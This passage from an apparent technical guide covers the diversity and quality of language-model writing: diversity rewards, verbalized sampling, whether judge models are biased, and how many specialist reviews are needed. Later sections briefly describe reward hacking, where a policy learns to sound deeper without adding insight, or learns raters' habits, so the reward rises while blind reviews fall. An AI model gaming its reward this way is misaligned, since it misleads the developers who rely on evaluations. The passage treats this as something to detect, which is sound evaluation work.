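All of these ways to encourage variety can reward nonsense. Suppose a policy writes eight answers about why the reform failed. Six give a lack of funding as the cause and score 0.5 each for quality, one gives the popular feature and scores 0.9, and one gives sunspots and scores 0.1. The developers then divide each score by the number of answers with the same idea. The funding answers drop to 0.08 each and the other two scores stay the same, so the sunspots answer ranks above six sensible ones. Developers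 should therefore reward variety only among answers that have already passed a check for accuracy.

Extra terms can also correct more specific drifts. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) noticed in *UniCreative* that policies in training made long stories too short and short pieces too long, so they added a separate length penalty for each.

### Asking for several answers

Verbalized sampling leaves the model unchanged. The user asks for several answers with a probability for each, and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who proposed the method, reported that it produced creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time did.

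The probabilities may not be what helps. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared the method with simply asking for a list. They added up the quality of all the different answers and divided by the highest possible total. With 50 answers to each open-ended question, the results were:

| Request | GPT-4o | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| A list of answers | 11.0% | 10.0% |
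| The same, with probabilities | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| The original prompt for verbalized sampling | 7.3% | 9.1% |

On simpler questions with a fixed set of answers, probabilities sometimes helped Llama slightly. A reward model scored the quality of answers to the open-ended questions, so a list might do less well with human judges. The answers in lists were also shorter and got worse further down. For insight, it may work better to ask for a list of one-sentence explanations and then have the policy develop the promising ones in full.

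A list can't prevent repetition across separate requests. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* found that banning overused names led models to overuse new ones. Having the model write a story with blanks for the names, then suggest several sets of names with probabilities, cut repetition by 89% on average. Adding a running count of names from earlier stories brought the reduction to 95%. Keeping such a count for ideas would be harder, because two answers can express the same idea in different words.

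Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, is a poor substitute. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models and found that unusual but valid words were mixed in with invalid ones, so a higher temperature made both more likely. Small error rates add up over a whole answer. If each of 200 word choices has a 99.5% chance of being valid, only 37% of answers contain no invalid words.

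### Whether a judge model can do the final check

Judge models are the cheapest way to check the finished policy, but they have usually gone through training similar to the policy's. If that training made them prefer predictable writing, they would give higher scores to the predictability that developers want to detect. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Versions from each stage of training wrote stories for ten prompts and then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

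The models' writing became more predictable after training. Measured with the other family's base model, surprisal per token (a word or part of a word) was 7–9% lower in the trained OLMo-2 models' stories and 24–25% lower in the trained Zephyr models' stories. The models' preferences as judges hardly changed. When the models judged which story was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable story rose by as much as one percentage point, although a rise of about five points can't be ruled out for the pairs that differed most.

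That is reassuring, but the word "creative" caused trouble again, as it had in the pilot described earlier. The researchers paired stories with copies whose words they had put in random order, and counted how often each model chose the intact story:

| Judge model | Asked which was "more creative" | Asked which was "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base model | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, three trained versions | 47–48% | 97–98% |
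| Zephyr, base model | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after imitating examples | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after DPO | 40% | 98% |

One version of Zephyr chose the scrambled text as more creative 87% of the time, perhaps because it equated "creative" with "unusual". Most of the other trained versions usually chose whichever text came first. These are small, old models, and current ones may well pass. Developers could adapt the test for insight by shuffling the steps in an argument and asking which version is more insightful.

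### How many answers specialists need to read

A judge model that passes can still make the same mistakes as the reward model, so the final evidence should come from specialists. They should read answers from the reference model and the trained policy in random order, without knowing which model wrote each one. Ideally, they are not the people whose ratings trained the reward model, since the policy may have learned those raters' habits.

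Rare qualities require large samples. To compare two models whose true shares of insightful answers are p₁ and p₂, developers need about

n = 7.85 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

answers from each. The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% risk of missing one that does. For a rise from 1% to 3%, the top line is 7.85 × 0.039 and the bottom line is 0.0004, so n is about 765.

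That assumes perfect raters. If a rater catches 80% of insightful answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the share of flagged answers rises only from 5.75% to 7.25%. The smaller difference is harder to detect among so many false flags:

| Who reads the answers | Share that counts as insightful | Answers needed per model | Total readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect raters | 1% to 3% | 765 | 1,530 |
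| One rater who catches 80% and wrongly flags 5% | 5.75% to 7.25% | 4,200 | 8,500 |
| Two such raters, who must both flag an answer | 0.9% to 2.2% | 1,450 | 3,100 |
| The same, but the second repeats half of the first's false flags | 3.1% to 4.3% | 3,700 | 7,900 |
| One such rater, then a thorough check that removes every false flag | 0.8% to 2.4% | 960 | 2,050 |

The last approach is the most practical. It needs about 1,920 quick readings and 125 thorough checks, in which a specialist has time to look up the evidence. The quick readings would take about 80 hours at two and a half minutes each.

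The thorough check also protects against a more serious error. Suppose training adds no insights but makes ordinary answers sound deeper, so the rater wrongly flags 7% of them instead of 5%. The share of flagged answers then rises to 7.7%, higher than if insights had tripled. A larger sample would only make developers more confident in the false conclusion that insights had increased.

All these figures assume that the answers are independent, so developers should use a different question for each one where they can.

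### Signs of success and failure

Specialists should also sort the confirmed insights by their central idea. The formula that *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* uses for repeated names works here too. If idea i appears c_i times among N insights, the chance that two randomly chosen insights share an idea is

Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / (N(N − 1))

If 20 of 30 confirmed insights blame the same popular feature and the other ten are all different, two insights picked at random have a 44% chance of making the same point. The policy would have learned mostly to blame that feature.

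| What developers compare | Sign of success | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and blind reviews over time | Both rise | The reward rises while the reviews get worse |
| Flagged answers after a thorough check | More of them hold up | Raters flag more, but no more hold up |
| Answers to many different questions | The explanation depends on the question | The same twist or phrase keeps returning |
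| Repeated answers to one question | Several defensible explanations | One explanation in different words |
| Questions from fields outside the training data | Insights also become more common there | The improvement disappears |
| Accuracy and stated confidence | Confidence still matches the evidence | Answers sound surer but contain more errors |

How training failed suggests what to fix. If the reviews improved and then got worse, developers can return to an earlier version of the policy and collect ratings on the outputs that the reward model scored too highly. If the reward rose but the reviews never improved, the reward model probably learned something other than insight, and more training won't help. If neither changed, the penalty may be too strong, or the policy's samples may contain too few insights for training to reinforce.
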